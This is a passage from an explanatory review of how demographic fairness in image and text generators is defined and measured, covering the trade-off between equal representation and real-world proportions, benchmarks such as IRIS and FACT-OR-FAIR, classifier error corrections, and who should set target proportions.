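The first four settings show too few men by either standard. The last three lie between the targets and have the same sum, so the sum gives no reason to choose one over another. Squaring the distances before adding them would favor the midpoint, 69% women, but only because squaring gives one large miss more weight than two moderate ones.

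Bochernitsan and colleagues studied a different trade-off, between balance and how well a picture matches its prompt. They looked for the *Pareto frontier*, the settings at which neither score can rise without the other falling. Most default settings were not on it. For example, adding Fair Diffusion to Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved the balance and slightly raised the match score, from 0.230 to 0.234. The match score did not reflect some damage, though, since DeCoDi's pictures often looked distorted or cartoonish.

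### How often the conflict arises

In Contreras's 2025 audit of 13 commercial image generators, the pictures of typically male professions and of professions without a stereotype showed, on average, more men than either the ideal or the realistic target, so generating more women would have helped on both standards. The average lay between the two targets only in typically female professions. Amazon's Nova Canvas fell between them in both typically male and typically female professions, so its developer would have had to choose which target to move toward.

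Text generators can miss both targets in the other direction. Gemini 1.5 Pro made nearly all the software engineers in its stories women, so writing about more men would have brought it closer to both.

When a prompt asks only for "a person", an even gender split nearly matches real proportions, because the world's population is close to half female. Even so, six of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested were more than ten points away from an even split. Three of the eight also drew white people in at least 80% of pictures, although white people are about 11% of the world's population. Drawing fewer white people would have brought those three models closer to both equal representation and real proportions.

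The labor statistics in IRIS give a rough idea of how large the conflict is across jobs. For the 32 US occupations that Zhao and colleagues list, the distance between the equal and real shares of women averages 0.25 and ranges from 0.008 for retail salespersons to 0.475 for electricians.

A developer who accepts approximate results can achieve both equal representation and fidelity in more occupations. Suppose equal representation allows 40% to 60% women, as in INFELM, and fidelity allows five percentage points on either side of the real share, as in Naik and Nushi. A generator could then pass both tests in 12 of the 32 occupations. These include doctors, for whom 45% women would satisfy both tests, but not nurses or carpenters.

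### More than two groups

With several groups, the same argument works with *total variation distance*. For two distributions *p* and *r*, this is

*TV*(*p*, *r*) = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ|.

The distance between two demographic mixes is the smallest fraction of pictures that would have to show a different group to turn one mix into the other. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses this distance to compare generated pictures with US census figures for race, for prompts that mention a surname, a job or a place. The two models closest to the census figures, Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, had average distances of 0.310 and 0.312, so on average about 31% of their pictures would have to show a different group to match.

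Total variation obeys the same rule as before:

*TV*(*q*, *u*) + *TV*(*q*, *b*) ≥ *TV*(*u*, *b*).

The sum is smallest exactly when every group's share lies between its equal share and its real share. If any group's share is outside that range, the generator can get closer to at least one target without moving away from the other.

For US doctors, the minimum depends on the attribute. By IRIS's figures, it is only 0.06 for gender, but 0.20 for the three age bands and 0.29 for the three skin-tone groups. The minimum for several attributes combined is at least as high as for any one of them, because considering just one attribute merges groups, which can hide differences but not create them. So a generator that could nearly satisfy both standards on doctors' gender would still clearly miss at least one of them on gender and skin tone combined.

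### Why steerability is different

Equal representation and fidelity both concern what happens when the prompt is "a nurse". Steerability concerns "a male nurse", which is another prompt with its own correct result. In principle, a generator can have any default and still follow every explicit request. The probability of a given picture of a nurse can be split into two parts:

*P*(picture | nurse) = Σ *P*(group | nurse) × *P*(picture | group, nurse).

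The first factor is the default mix, and the second is what the generator draws for a given group. A developer could change only the default mix, for example by adding a randomly chosen gender to every prompt that lacks one. This requires good steerability, since a generator that doesn't follow "male" in a user's prompt won't follow it when a developer adds it either.

In practice, the two factors come from the same network, and training that changes one can disturb the other. Training data that matched the real workforce would also contain few examples of some groups. According to IRIS's figures, about one US nurse in 850 would be a man aged 65 or over with dark skin if gender, age and skin tone were independent. A model trained on such data might have the right default but draw these men badly. Balanced data would give it more examples of them.

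Hidden prompts can cause a conflict more directly when software adds a request for variety to a prompt that already specifies who should appear. Google's Gemini had a related fault in February 2024, when it refused some requests that named an ethnicity. A rule that leaves explicit requests unchanged would avoid the conflict, so the conflict is an engineering fault and not a consequence of the standards themselves.

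### What IRIS measures

IRIS is the most direct attempt to score the same systems on all three standards. Zhao and colleagues tested seven unified models, which both answer questions about pictures and draw them. For comparison, they also tested five specialist models, three that only draw and two that only answer questions. All are open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

Each of the ten models that can generate images made 160 pictures for each of 52 occupations, about 83,000 in all, from prompts such as "a photo of a doctor". The tests of equal representation and fidelity used the same pictures, while the steerability test used a separate set.

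IRIS also tests how models interpret pictures. For equality, a model must name the occupation of the person shown, and the score depends on whether it is equally accurate for every group. For fidelity, the model receives a blank white picture and a description such as "a female, young, light-skinned adult", and must choose the most likely of a few randomly selected jobs. IRIS uses thousands of these choices to estimate the model's assumptions about who does which job. For steerability, the model receives pairs of pictures that differ mainly in one demographic attribute. It rates the people in them on qualities such as how competent they look, and answers factual questions about them.

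Models that did well on these questions did not always draw well. Harmon had the best equality score of the nine models tested on pictures, but its drawings were the second least balanced of the seven unified models, after BLIP3-o's. BLIP3-o had the best score for knowledge of real proportions and the worst for drawing them. That knowledge score is doubtful because one part of it measures how far a model's mistakes drift from the real demographics of the correct job, and in the published numbers a larger drift seems to raise the score.

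In total, IRIS has 60 measures. Each is zero at the ideal, and the square root of the sum of their squares gives a distance *M* for each standard and task. A formula then turns distance into a score:

score = *S* × *e*^(−*KM*).

Zhao and colleagues chose the constants *S* and *K* so that the median unified model would score about 60, which means the maximum score is not fixed at 100. In the drawing tests, a perfect model would score 58,000 for equal representation, 132 for fidelity and 85 for steerability. A score of 79 is therefore close to perfect for steerability but very far from it for equal representation.

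The table gives the drawing scores, where higher is better. The last column is representation disparity for gender, where lower is better.

| Model | Equal representation | Fidelity | Steerability | Gender disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 82.6 | 69.1 | 60.9 | 0.75 |
| Show-o | 70.0 | 68.2 | 54.6 | 0.80 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 64.6 | 62.4 | 45.9 | 0.81 |
| VILA-U | 59.9 | 40.7 | 65.0 | 0.94 |
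| Janus-Pro | 56.8 | 42.5 | 69.3 | 0.89 |
| Harmon | 50.0 | 60.5 | 50.0 | 0.90 |
| BLIP3-o | 35.3 | 34.7 | 78.8 | 0.98 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (drawing only) | 273.2 | 80.5 | 50.4 | 0.59 |
| LlamaGen (drawing only) | 237.9 | 83.6 | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| FLUX.1-dev (drawing only) | 94.1 | 72.5 | 52.8 | 0.74 |

Bagel is the only model that scores above 60, the IRIS threshold for high performance, on all three standards. But a score of 60 is only about the median of the seven models. Bagel passes all three tests even though its gender disparity of 0.75, which corresponds to an average split of about 87 to 13, is far from equal representation.

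The overall IRIS score, which also covers the questions about pictures, hides such differences. VILA-U scored 60.7 and Show-o 60.0, although Show-o had much better defaults and VILA-U followed counter-stereotypical requests more reliably.

### Why equality and fidelity rose together

Across the seven unified models in the table, equal representation and fidelity scores have a correlation of about +0.76, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the other. If the conflict between these two standards dominated the results, the correlation would be negative. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss this pair, but emphasize the correlation between fidelity and steerability, which is −0.80. The correlation between equal representation and steerability is about −0.48.

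The nurse example explains the positive correlation. Across the 32 US occupations, the real workforce has an average gender disparity of 0.50, equivalent to a 75-25 split in every job. All seven unified models were more one-sided, with average disparities from 0.75 to 0.98. Most of their errors are therefore probably like drawing only female nurses, where a less extreme mix would be better by both standards.

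Their fidelity was so poor that ignoring the real proportions altogether would often have worked better. A generator that drew exactly half women in all 32 occupations would have an average gender divergence from the US figures of about 0.08. Six of the seven unified models scored 0.09 or more, and higher is worse. (This assumes that IRIS averages the divergence over occupations. It also uses base-2 logarithms, and natural logarithms would make the even split look better still.)

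Zhao and colleagues note that no model excelled on every standard and call this strong evidence for theorems under which different kinds of fairness cannot all hold at once. The evidence is weak, because such a theorem limits the best possible system and these models are nowhere near that limit. Their results don't show that a better system couldn't meet every standard.

Seven models are also too few to establish any of these correlations firmly. The 95% confidence interval is 0.02 to 0.96 for the +0.76 correlation and −0.97 to −0.10 for the −0.80 correlation. Leaving out BLIP3-o, the most extreme model, weakens them to 0.59 and −0.66. Adding the three drawing specialists and using the raw distances gives 0.78 and −0.84, which is somewhat reassuring, but ten models is still a small sample.

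If the negative correlation between fidelity and steerability is real, one explanation is that some models follow the words of a prompt closely but vary little in everything else. Such a model would draw nearly the same nurse each time unless the prompt specified a different one. This explanation fits BLIP3-o, whose success rate fell by only seven points when requests went against its default. If it had ignored the demographic words, its one-sided default would have produced a very large drop. The explanation also fits Park and colleagues' finding that generators with a language model match their prompts better but have more skewed defaults.

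If this explanation is right, the correlation does not prevent a model from meeting both standards. BLIP3-o had the worst defaults of the ten models, but it may be among the easiest to correct, because a developer could insert attributes into its prompts and expect it to follow them. Nobody has tried this within IRIS.

### Questions with one right answer

Another approach is to require factual answers to some prompts and even treatment of groups in others. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *FACT-OR-FAIR*, from 19 US statistics, including income, crime and life expectancy. *Objective queries* ask which gender or race has the highest or lowest rate. *Subjective queries* ask for a judgment about individuals in a given situation, such as which of four people a security guard should consider least likely to have shoplifted. Statistics about groups don't answer that question,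 so Huang and colleagues want the answers spread evenly across groups.

They measure factuality as the share of correct answers to objective queries. Fairness combines two scores. *E* is the normalized entropy of the answers, which is 1 when every group appears equally often. *L* compares the answers to "highest" and "lowest" questions about the same statistic and is 1 when the two sets have the same mix. The combined score is

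fairness = *E* + *L* − *E* × *L*.

The formula gives a perfect score if either part is perfect. A model that answers "male" to everything has an *E* of 0 and an *L* of 1, so it counts as completely fair. Huang and colleagues accept this because such a model does not link either gender to good or bad outcomes. The same model would be as unfair as possible by the standard of equal representation.

They also prove that factuality and entropy conflict. Suppose a question has *k* possible answers and a model gives the correct one a fraction *a* of the time. Entropy is highest when the remaining answers are spread evenly over the *k* − 1 wrong options, so it cannot exceed

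−[*a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*.

With two options, a model that is right half the time can have an entropy of at most 1. At 95.6% correct, the maximum is 0.26, and at 100% it is 0.

The proof is sound, but it applies only when the same question has a single correct answer and should also receive evenly spread answers. No question in the test meets both conditions. GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the objective gender questions correctly and had an entropy of 0.97 on the basic subjective ones. If the two sets of questions were the same, the theorem would limit that entropy to 0.26.

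The table shows three of the six language models and all four image generators, most of them from 2023 or 2024. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time for gender and 25% for race.

| Model | Correct, gender | Correct, race | Fairness, gender | Fairness, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 54.6% | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 90B | 96.7% | 47.2% | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4% | 44.4% | 98.1 | 97.7 |
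| DALL·E 3 | 58.4% | 30.3% | 96.4 | 84.9 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 52.0% | 22.5% | 98.6 | 74.4 |
| Midjourney | 48.9% | 25.4% | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| FLUX 1.1 Pro | 49.1% | 23.5% | 91.7 | 30.4 |

The language models did well on both tasks for gender but were often wrong about race. The image generators performed close to chance. Midjourney had a fairness score of 99.0 for gender even though its entropy was only 0.74, which corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21.

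The image results are weak evidence about demographic fidelity. Each objective prompt is for a portrait of "a person representing" the highest or lowest rate of something, and the picture counts as correct only if it shows the group with that rate. But the group with the highest rate can still be a small share of the people affected. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a population and has a poverty rate of 20%, while everyone else has a rate of 10%. The minority is then only 18% of the poor. A faithful generator would show it in 18% of pictures of poor people, and this test would mark the other 82% wrong.

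Huang and colleagues also found that facts about groups can influence judgments about individuals. When the prompt first stated which race had the highest rate, GPT-4o picked someone of that race for "highest" questions 49.6% of the time, compared with 25% for an even spread. Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. A true statistic can be a reason to adjust a guess about a stranger's health risk, but it is a poor reason to suspect a particular customer of theft.

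### When groups should be treated differently

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers too often treat any difference between groups as bias. Treating groups alike is sometimes a mistake. For example, the compulsory draft in the United States applies only to men, and a synagogue hiring a director may in some cases restrict the search to Jewish candidates. Of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models, 32 rewarded treating every group the same.

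They sort test questions by what could make an answer correct. *Descriptive* questions have a factual answer, such as whether a group is overrepresented in a job. *Normative* questions depend on a value that the test should state, such as whether more effort is needed to recruit an underrepresented group into a job. *Correlation* questions leave open whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it should be. Sentences to complete, such as "The woman worked as", and most stories about characters are correlation questions.

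Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 descriptive or normative questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. *Difference awareness* is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. *Contextual awareness* checks whether it makes distinctions only where they belong:

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated alike).

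A model that always made distinctions could do well on the first measure but not on the second. Guessing gives one third on both.

The researchers tested ten language models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might, once told to avoid bias, say that neither gender was. Instructions to notice differences led models to make distinctions where they should not have.

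These were multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show how a model would choose characters or draw people. But they suggest that a single standing instruction, whichever standard it favors, is unlikely to be enough for a model to work out which standard applies.

### Sorting prompts by purpose

A system could avoid much of the conflict by working out what each prompt is for and applying the standard that fits. If a user names an attribute, the system would follow the request. If the prompt refers to particular people, such as the founding fathers, it would use the historical facts. It would use real proportions for pictures of the US nursing workforce as it is today, and equal shares for a children's book that shows anyone can become a nurse. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar division between market research and children's illustration.

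Sorting does not have to be perfect to be useful. If a system wrongly applies equal shares of women and men to one in ten requests for a realistic picture of US nurses, women will make up 84.0% of the pictures instead of 87.8%, an error of 3.8 points. The error in the overall mix is the rate of wrong sorting times the difference between the equal and realistic shares, so mistakes matter most for jobs like nursing and hardly at all for retail sales. But a market researcher whose requests for nurses are all sorted wrongly gets an error of 38 points.

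Some purposes also require both standards. A school poster about nursing may be meant to show what nurses do today and to encourage boys to consider the job. No rule for sorting prompts can determine how to balance those aims, and a picture made for one purpose may later be used for another.

"A doctor", the prompt that started the dispute, is the hardest to classify because it does not say whether the user wants the world as it is or as it should be. Wang and colleagues would call it a correlation question. They left such questions out of their tests because they saw no basis for marking an answer right or wrong. For stories and similar tasks, they suggest giving the user several options, as some translation software does for the Turkish "o bir doktor", which can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor".

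A system that asks users to state a target also needs a default for those who don't. *Who Defines Fairness?* describes a system in which the user can choose equal shares, the proportions of a region or a custom mix. A language model then writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin". If a user asks for "demographically neutral" pictures, the system falls back on equal shares, but the paper's experiments used global statistics by default when these were available.

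Offering several options works well for a sentence with two possible pronouns, because the software can show both. Pictures of people have many more possible combinations, so software that shows only a few must still choose a mix. If an application offers four pictures of a nurse, equal representation requires two men in each set, while fidelity to real proportions requires one man in every second set.

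## How far can the measurements be trusted?

To audit an image generator, researchers generate pictures from prompts, label the people in them with a classifier, and then calculate group shares and a score. Errors can enter at every step. The wording of a prompt can change who appears, a small batch can be lopsided by chance, and some requests produce no picture. The classifier can mislabel a face or have no label that fits it, and a single score may not distinguish between several faults. Audits of text often count pronouns or names instead, which removes much of the labeling error but none of the other errors.

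### Wording and chance

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, a 2023 paper by Christopher Teo, Milad Abdollahzadeh and Ngai-Man Cheung, isolates the effect of wording by having people label the pictures. Women made up 18.6% of the faces an early Stable Diffusion model drew for "an individual", 22.6% for "one person", 26.2% for "a human being" and 54.8% for "a person". IRIS uses a single template for all its occupations, so it does not show how much its results depend on wording.

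The typical error from chance in a measured share is

√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*),

where *q* is the true share and *n* the number of pictures. With 20 pictures and a true share of one half, it is about 11 percentage points. A balanced generator will usually draw between 6 and 14 women in 20 pictures, and about one batch in 24 will fall outside even that range. Halving the error takes four times as many pictures. Gupta and Brown used 100 pictures for each combination of occupation and model, which gives a 95% margin of 9.8 points either way. In 16 of their 80 combinations, the result was within that margin of an even split, and they treat those results as only indicative.

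Chance also inflates some scores. Representation disparity cannot fall below zero, so any accidental imbalance raises the score of a balanced generator. With 20 pictures, a balanced generator would average about 0.18 for gender. With the 160 pictures per occupation that IRIS uses, it would average 0.06 for gender, but 0.19 for the 18 combinations of gender, age and skin tone. The models in IRIS scored at least 0.78 on those combinations, so little of their skew is due to chance, though chance would matter more for a nearly balanced generator.

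### Pictures missing from the count

*Position* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) points out that audits often drop refusals as missing data. Suppose a generator refuses 30 of 100 requests for a Black teacher and 5 of 100 for a white teacher, but otherwise always draws a teacher of the requested race. Its success rate is 100% for both groups if we count only finished pictures, but 70% and 95% if we count all requests. The second measure is better for steerability, because a user whose request is refused doesn't get the picture they asked for.

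A refusal shows no one who could be counted in a group, so for default demographics it makes more sense to report the refusal rate alongside each group's share. The refusal rate can be high, as it was for Nano Banana 2 in IMPLICIT-Bench.

Pictures can also be excluded after generation. *BiasIG* (2026) discards a picture if the labeling model repeatedly fails to give a usable answer. If that happens more often for one group, the group's measured share falls.

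Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026) instead keep "unknown" as a third gender category in *T2I-BiasBench*. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a doctor performing surgery. The doctor was male in 24% of the pictures, and masks and gowns hid the gender in 42%, which leaves about 34% women. The bias score was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest in the study. But if the hidden doctors were counted as men or women, women's share could be anywhere from 34% to 76%.

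Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that the masks artificially lowered the score, yet they also recommend such prompts as an easy way to reduce bias. Hiding a face avoids showing viewers a stereotype, but it is not evidence of equal representation.

### What a classifier's mistakes do to a share

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a fraction *a* of a group's members and a fraction *c* of everyone else. On average, the group's measured share *m* will be

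*m* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*).

If a generator shows women in 10% of its pictures, a classifier that is right 88% of the time for both women and men will put the share of women at 19.6%. In 100 pictures, it will on average correctly label 8.8 of the 10 women and mislabel 10.8 of the 90 men as women. The generator will look much more balanced than it is, and generating more pictures will not correct this error.

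In *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo and Cheung (2021) found that less accurate classifiers made the most skewed datasets look fairer and balanced ones look less fair, which they call a "pinching effect". Balanced output can look skewed when the classifier is more accurate for one group than another. For example, a classifier that recognizes 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men would measure a balanced generator at about 44% women.

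If *a* and *c* are known, rearranging the equation recovers the true share:

*q* = (*m* − (1 − *c*)) / (*a* + *c* − 1).

In the example, (0.196 − 0.12)/0.76 gives 0.10 again. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung introduced this correction for generative models in 2023 and tested it against hand-labeled pictures. The table shows the share of women. StyleGAN2 is an older generator that produces faces without a prompt.

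| Generator | Classifier | Hand-labeled | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2 | VGG-16 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual" | CLIP | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |

The paper gives errors as a percentage of the true share. With ResNet-18, correction reduced the error for StyleGAN2 from 4.98% to 0.62%, or from about 3.2 percentage points to 0.4. Across the four Stable Diffusion prompts, it reduced the average error from 5.75% to 0.44%. Even before correction, the Stable Diffusion errors were under two points, far smaller than the 36-point gap between "an individual" and "a person". But errors of this size could hide the improvements that some papers claim. Teo and his co-authors cite reported gains of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32% from debiasing methods.

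The correction works only if the auditor knows how accurate the classifier is on similar pictures. If the classifier in the earlier example were 93% accurate, the measured share would be 15.6%. Correcting that figure as if the accuracy were 88% would give 4.7% instead of the true 10%. The correction also increases sampling error, by about a third at 88% accuracy.

Accuracy varies between classifiers. ResNet-18 was about 97% accurate for gender and VGG-16 about 86%, so VGG-16's uncorrected figure for StyleGAN2 was much further off. Gupta and Brown used another classifier, DeepFace. One of them checked 50 pictures by hand and agreed with DeepFace's label on 48. With a sample that small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%.

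Large skews remain even after allowing for such errors. To turn an even split into the 76.4% men that Gupta and Brown report, DeepFace would have to label more than half of all women as men and no men as women. Wei and colleagues make a similar argument about the surplus of white faces in their audit. The argument is weaker when differences are small and error rates vary between groups. Wei and colleagues' attractiveness classifier, for example, was wrong for 23% of female faces and 9% of male ones.

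### The classifier behind IRIS

The 88% in the example is the headline accuracy of ARES, the classifier that Zhao and colleagues built for IRIS. ARES sends easy pictures to small image models and difficult ones to a larger model. The figure comes from 200 pictures and seems to count a picture as correct only if age, gender and skin tone are all right, because accuracy on the same pictures was 94.5% for age and gender and 91.5% for skin tone. Applying 88% to gender alone would therefore greatly overstate the error.

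A more useful test used 720 hand-labeled pictures, with 40 for each of the 18 combinations of attributes.

| Attribute | Overall accuracy | Accuracy by group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 98.9% | Women 98.6%, men 99.2% |
| Age | 93.2% | Young 92.9%, middle-aged 91.3%, older 95.4% |
| Skin tone | 90.4% | Light 89.6%, medium 87.9%, dark 93.8% |

At these rates, a true share of 10% women would be measured as 10.6%, so classifier error barely affects the gender results in IRIS. The skin tone results are less reliable. If a generator showed 90% light, 10% medium and no dark skin, the measured shares would be roughly 82%, 17% and 1%, and the measured disparity would be 0.80 instead of 0.90. Zhao and colleagues calculate their scores from the uncorrected labels, but they publish the full pattern of errors, so others could correct the scores.

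### People who do not fit the labels

If a classifier and the human labelers used to test it can choose only between two genders, the accuracy test won't count it as a mistake when the classifier assigns one of them to an androgynous figure. Raza and colleagues used four human labelers and allowed "ambiguous" as an answer. Before the labelers discussed their differences, their agreement on gender was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good evidence that people judge gender in these pictures the same way.

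Skin tone has no natural boundaries, and images can misrepresent it. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, cameras and backgrounds shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. IRIS groups the steps into light, medium and dark, so a one-step shift can move a figure into a different group. The grouping also hides variation, since a generator that drew every medium-toned person at the lightest of the four medium steps would get the same score as one that used all four.

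### Many measures in one score

*T2I-BiasBench* has 13 measures, but its composite score for pictures of people averages only three:

composite = (*P* + (1 − *H*) + *C*) / 3.

*P* is the gap between two groups' shares, *H* is normalized entropy and *C* is the proportion of stereotyped terms among selected words in the picture captions. *P* and *H* both measure imbalance, so the composite largely counts it twice. The table shows the composite for three prompts about people, a related score for two prompts about animals and insects, and the resulting averages. Lower scores are better.

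| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | BK-SDM | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Koala Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most beautiful person | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Doctor | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Festival in India | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Animal | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Insect | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Average of all five | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Average of the first three | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

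Jaiswal and colleagues use the average of all five, which puts Gemini third. Leaving out the prompts with no people in them puts it last, and leaving out the doctor prompt as well puts it first. Its score for doctors is based on 15 pictures, all of women. The composite doesn't show which gender is missing, so a reader could easily assume Gemini drew only men. Bias amplification, another of the 13 measures, is reported as 0.00 for the same 15 pictures, the best possible score, but the paper's own formula gives 1.33, the worst possible.

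Merging scores can also make a change for the worse look like progress. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested a method called Embedding Arithmetic on pictures of two to four people made by FLUX.1-dev. Across all the pictures, the deviation from racial balance fell from 0.75 to 0.08, where 0 is balanced. Within each picture, however, diversity of race and gender fell from 0.52 to 0.29, where 1 is the maximum, because the method pushed everyone in a picture toward the same group. Averaging the deviation with one minus the diversity gives 0.61 before and 0.40 after, which looks like an improvement even though the results are worse for someone who wants a picture of a mixed team.

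Zhao and colleagues removed each of the 60 IRIS measures in turn to check how much the overall ranking depends on any one of them. At most two pairs of neighboring models swapped places, which suggests that no single measure determines the ranking. The mix of measures still matters, though, and only 17 of the 60 concern generating images, while the other 43 concern interpreting them.

### Why results from different papers rarely compare

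Vladimirova and colleagues tested how much an audit's result depends on its design by giving one model different tasks. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to write 3,200 texts about men and women who were Christian or Muslim. For each task, they calculated the share of each group's texts that contained stereotyped keywords. The highest share among the four groups was 6.5% for descriptions of job applicants, 23% for stories, 13% for reports of workplace incidents and 4% for personnel memos.

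An auditor using a 5% threshold would flag the model after testing stories but pass it after testing memos. The memo rate comes from only 8 of 200 texts, too few to distinguish 4% from 5%, but chance cannot explain the gap between memos and stories. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the model treats groups unequally. All four groups exceeded 5% in the stories, and their rates were nearly the same when the researchers pooled the tasks.

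Vladimirova and colleagues propose that developers and researchers publish a *Fairness Card* with any model, deployed system or paper for which they make a fairness claim. It has eight required fields:

- the model version and how users reach it
- its intended use
- the harms considered
- the groups and combinations tested
- the test procedure, including prompts, paraphrases, sampling settings and the treatment of refusals
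- the measures and pass marks
- any mitigations and their costs
- plans for monitoring after release

Academic papers could use a shorter version.

One objection is that companies would fill in the card as a formality, or choose prompts that make their model look good. Vladimirova and colleagues accept that companies can game the cards, but reply that disclosure would at least let others see and challenge such choices. They do not want the card to settle what counts as fair.

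That seems right, though disclosure alone would not make results comparable. If one audit used stories and another used memos, disclosing this explains why they disagree, but readers still can't tell what either would have found with the other's prompts. Auditors would need to share some prompts to find out. The eight fields also require auditors to name any labeling model but not to report its error rate for each group, which is needed to apply the 2023 correction.

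## Who should choose the proportions?

Someone has to choose target proportions before an auditor can measure how far a generator is from them. So far the developer has usually chosen them, by training the model and writing any hidden instructions. They could also be chosen by the user, a government, or the organization that deploys the generator, such as a hospital that gives it to its staff. More than one of them can have a say, since a user can override the developer's default.

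### What users in one study preferred

Richter and colleagues asked people which gender mix they found appropriate in generated pictures. They recruited 719 participants in the United States, representative in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first estimated how many out of ten CEOs, firefighters, nurses, thieves, terrorists and "kindergartners" were men or women. "Kindergartners" presumably meant kindergarten teachers, as in German, since participants thought only 21% were men. Nine unrelated questions, such as how many people have depression, hid the purpose of the study.

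Each participant then saw 11 generated images for one category, each showing ten people, with the number of women ranging from none to ten. The participant chose the mix they thought was appropriate. The last five columns of the table compare that choice with the participant's earlier estimate.

| Category | Men, average estimate | Same as estimate | Closer to even | Exactly even | Smaller gender in majority | More one-sided |
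|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 80% | 18% | 43% | 5% | 16% | 12% |
| Firefighter | 82% | 32% | 14% | 4% | 10% | 37% |
| Nurse | 24% | 26% | 29% | 9% | 12% | 18% |
| Kindergarten teacher | 21% | 30% | 21% | 3% | 8% | 33% |
| Terrorist | 85% | 24% | 23% | 3% | 13% | 32% |
| Thief | 73% | 26% | 14% | 4% | 12% | 31% |

(Rows add up to less than 100% because the researchers left out people who estimated an even split or thought the smaller gender was the larger one.)

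Across all categories, only 5% of people chose an even split between genders. Another 12% wanted the smaller gender to be the majority, which the researchers count as substantive equality, and 26% chose exactly the share they had estimated. A further 14% wanted only the larger gender. Richter and colleagues suggest that these people were looking for a typical example of the category, not a cross-section.

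The 26% probably understates how many people were trying to match reality. Of those who chose a mix closer to even or more one-sided than their estimate, two-thirds were off by ten points, the smallest possible step. After 15 estimates, some may have forgotten what they had answered. Counting everyone who was off by ten points as a match brings the total to about six in ten.

Forgetting does not explain the answers about CEOs, though. It should produce errors in both directions, but 43% of participants moved toward an even split and only 12% moved away from it. Participants wanted the pictures to show about 14 percentage points fewer male CEOs than they thought there were, so roughly one-third of the CEOs shown would be women. The preferred mix was also reliably closer to even for nurses and terrorists. For the other three categories, the average preference did not differ significantly from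 the average estimate. Neither the participants' gender nor their score on a scale of sexist attitudes made a significant difference.

### Real proportions or believed ones

The study compared participants' preferences with their beliefs about the real proportions, which were sometimes far from accurate. Participants thought 24% of nurses in the United States were men, about twice the real share, and preferred pictures with about 35% men. For nurses, the average preference was therefore closer to an even split (15 points away) than to the real workforce (about 23 points away).

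Whether a preference for about 34% women among CEOs is close to the real proportion depends on the reference population. Women make up roughly 10% of Fortune 500 chief executives, but 31% of all chief executives in US labor data.

A developer who wants to follow users' preferences therefore has to decide whether people wanted accurate pictures or familiar ones, because the study doesn't show which. Real proportions would serve people who want accuracy better than their own guesses, even when the result surprises them, but the guesses are the better target if people want familiarity. Pictures also influence what people believe about occupations, so a default tuned to those beliefs could help keep them in place.

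Belief and preference were also less closely linked among individuals. For every ten percentage points more men that someone believed were in a category, their preferred picture had on average 4.5 to 7 points more men, depending on the statistical model. Perfect matching would give ten, although the figure would be lower if people forgot their answers.

Richter and colleagues tested only gender, and only in one country. Their participants judged pictures of ten people, which can show a mix, whereas a user who asks for one CEO gets either a man or a woman. The researchers gave participants no arguments for the different standards, and think that reflection might change some preferences.

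The researchers also say that a preference does not determine what is right. A majority can prefer something unfair to the people in the pictures, who have no say. But they warn that a company that tries to educate its users through pictures may provoke a backlash, and they ask designers who depart from users' expectations to state the values behind that choice.

### Letting someone declare a target

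In *target-based prompting*, the user or the deploying organization states the proportions in advance, so others can check the pictures against them. Marzia Binta Nizam and James Davis tested this in *Who Defines Fairness?* with four older generators. After the user picks a goal such as US statistics, a language model (GPT-4o in the tests) looks for figures and returns them with its sources and a confidence rating. In the paper's example for "doctor", the figures are 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. The software multiplies each share by the number of pictures and writes a separate prompt for each group. If the language model has no reliable figures, as for "a happy person", the software uses equal shares of six skin types.

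Nizam and Davis measured the error as the sum of the squared differences between generated and target shares, which is the fairness discrepancy *F* without its square root. The table gives this error averaged over 30 occupations, with a target of one-third each for light, medium and dark skin.

| Generator | Ordinary prompt | Target-based prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
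| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
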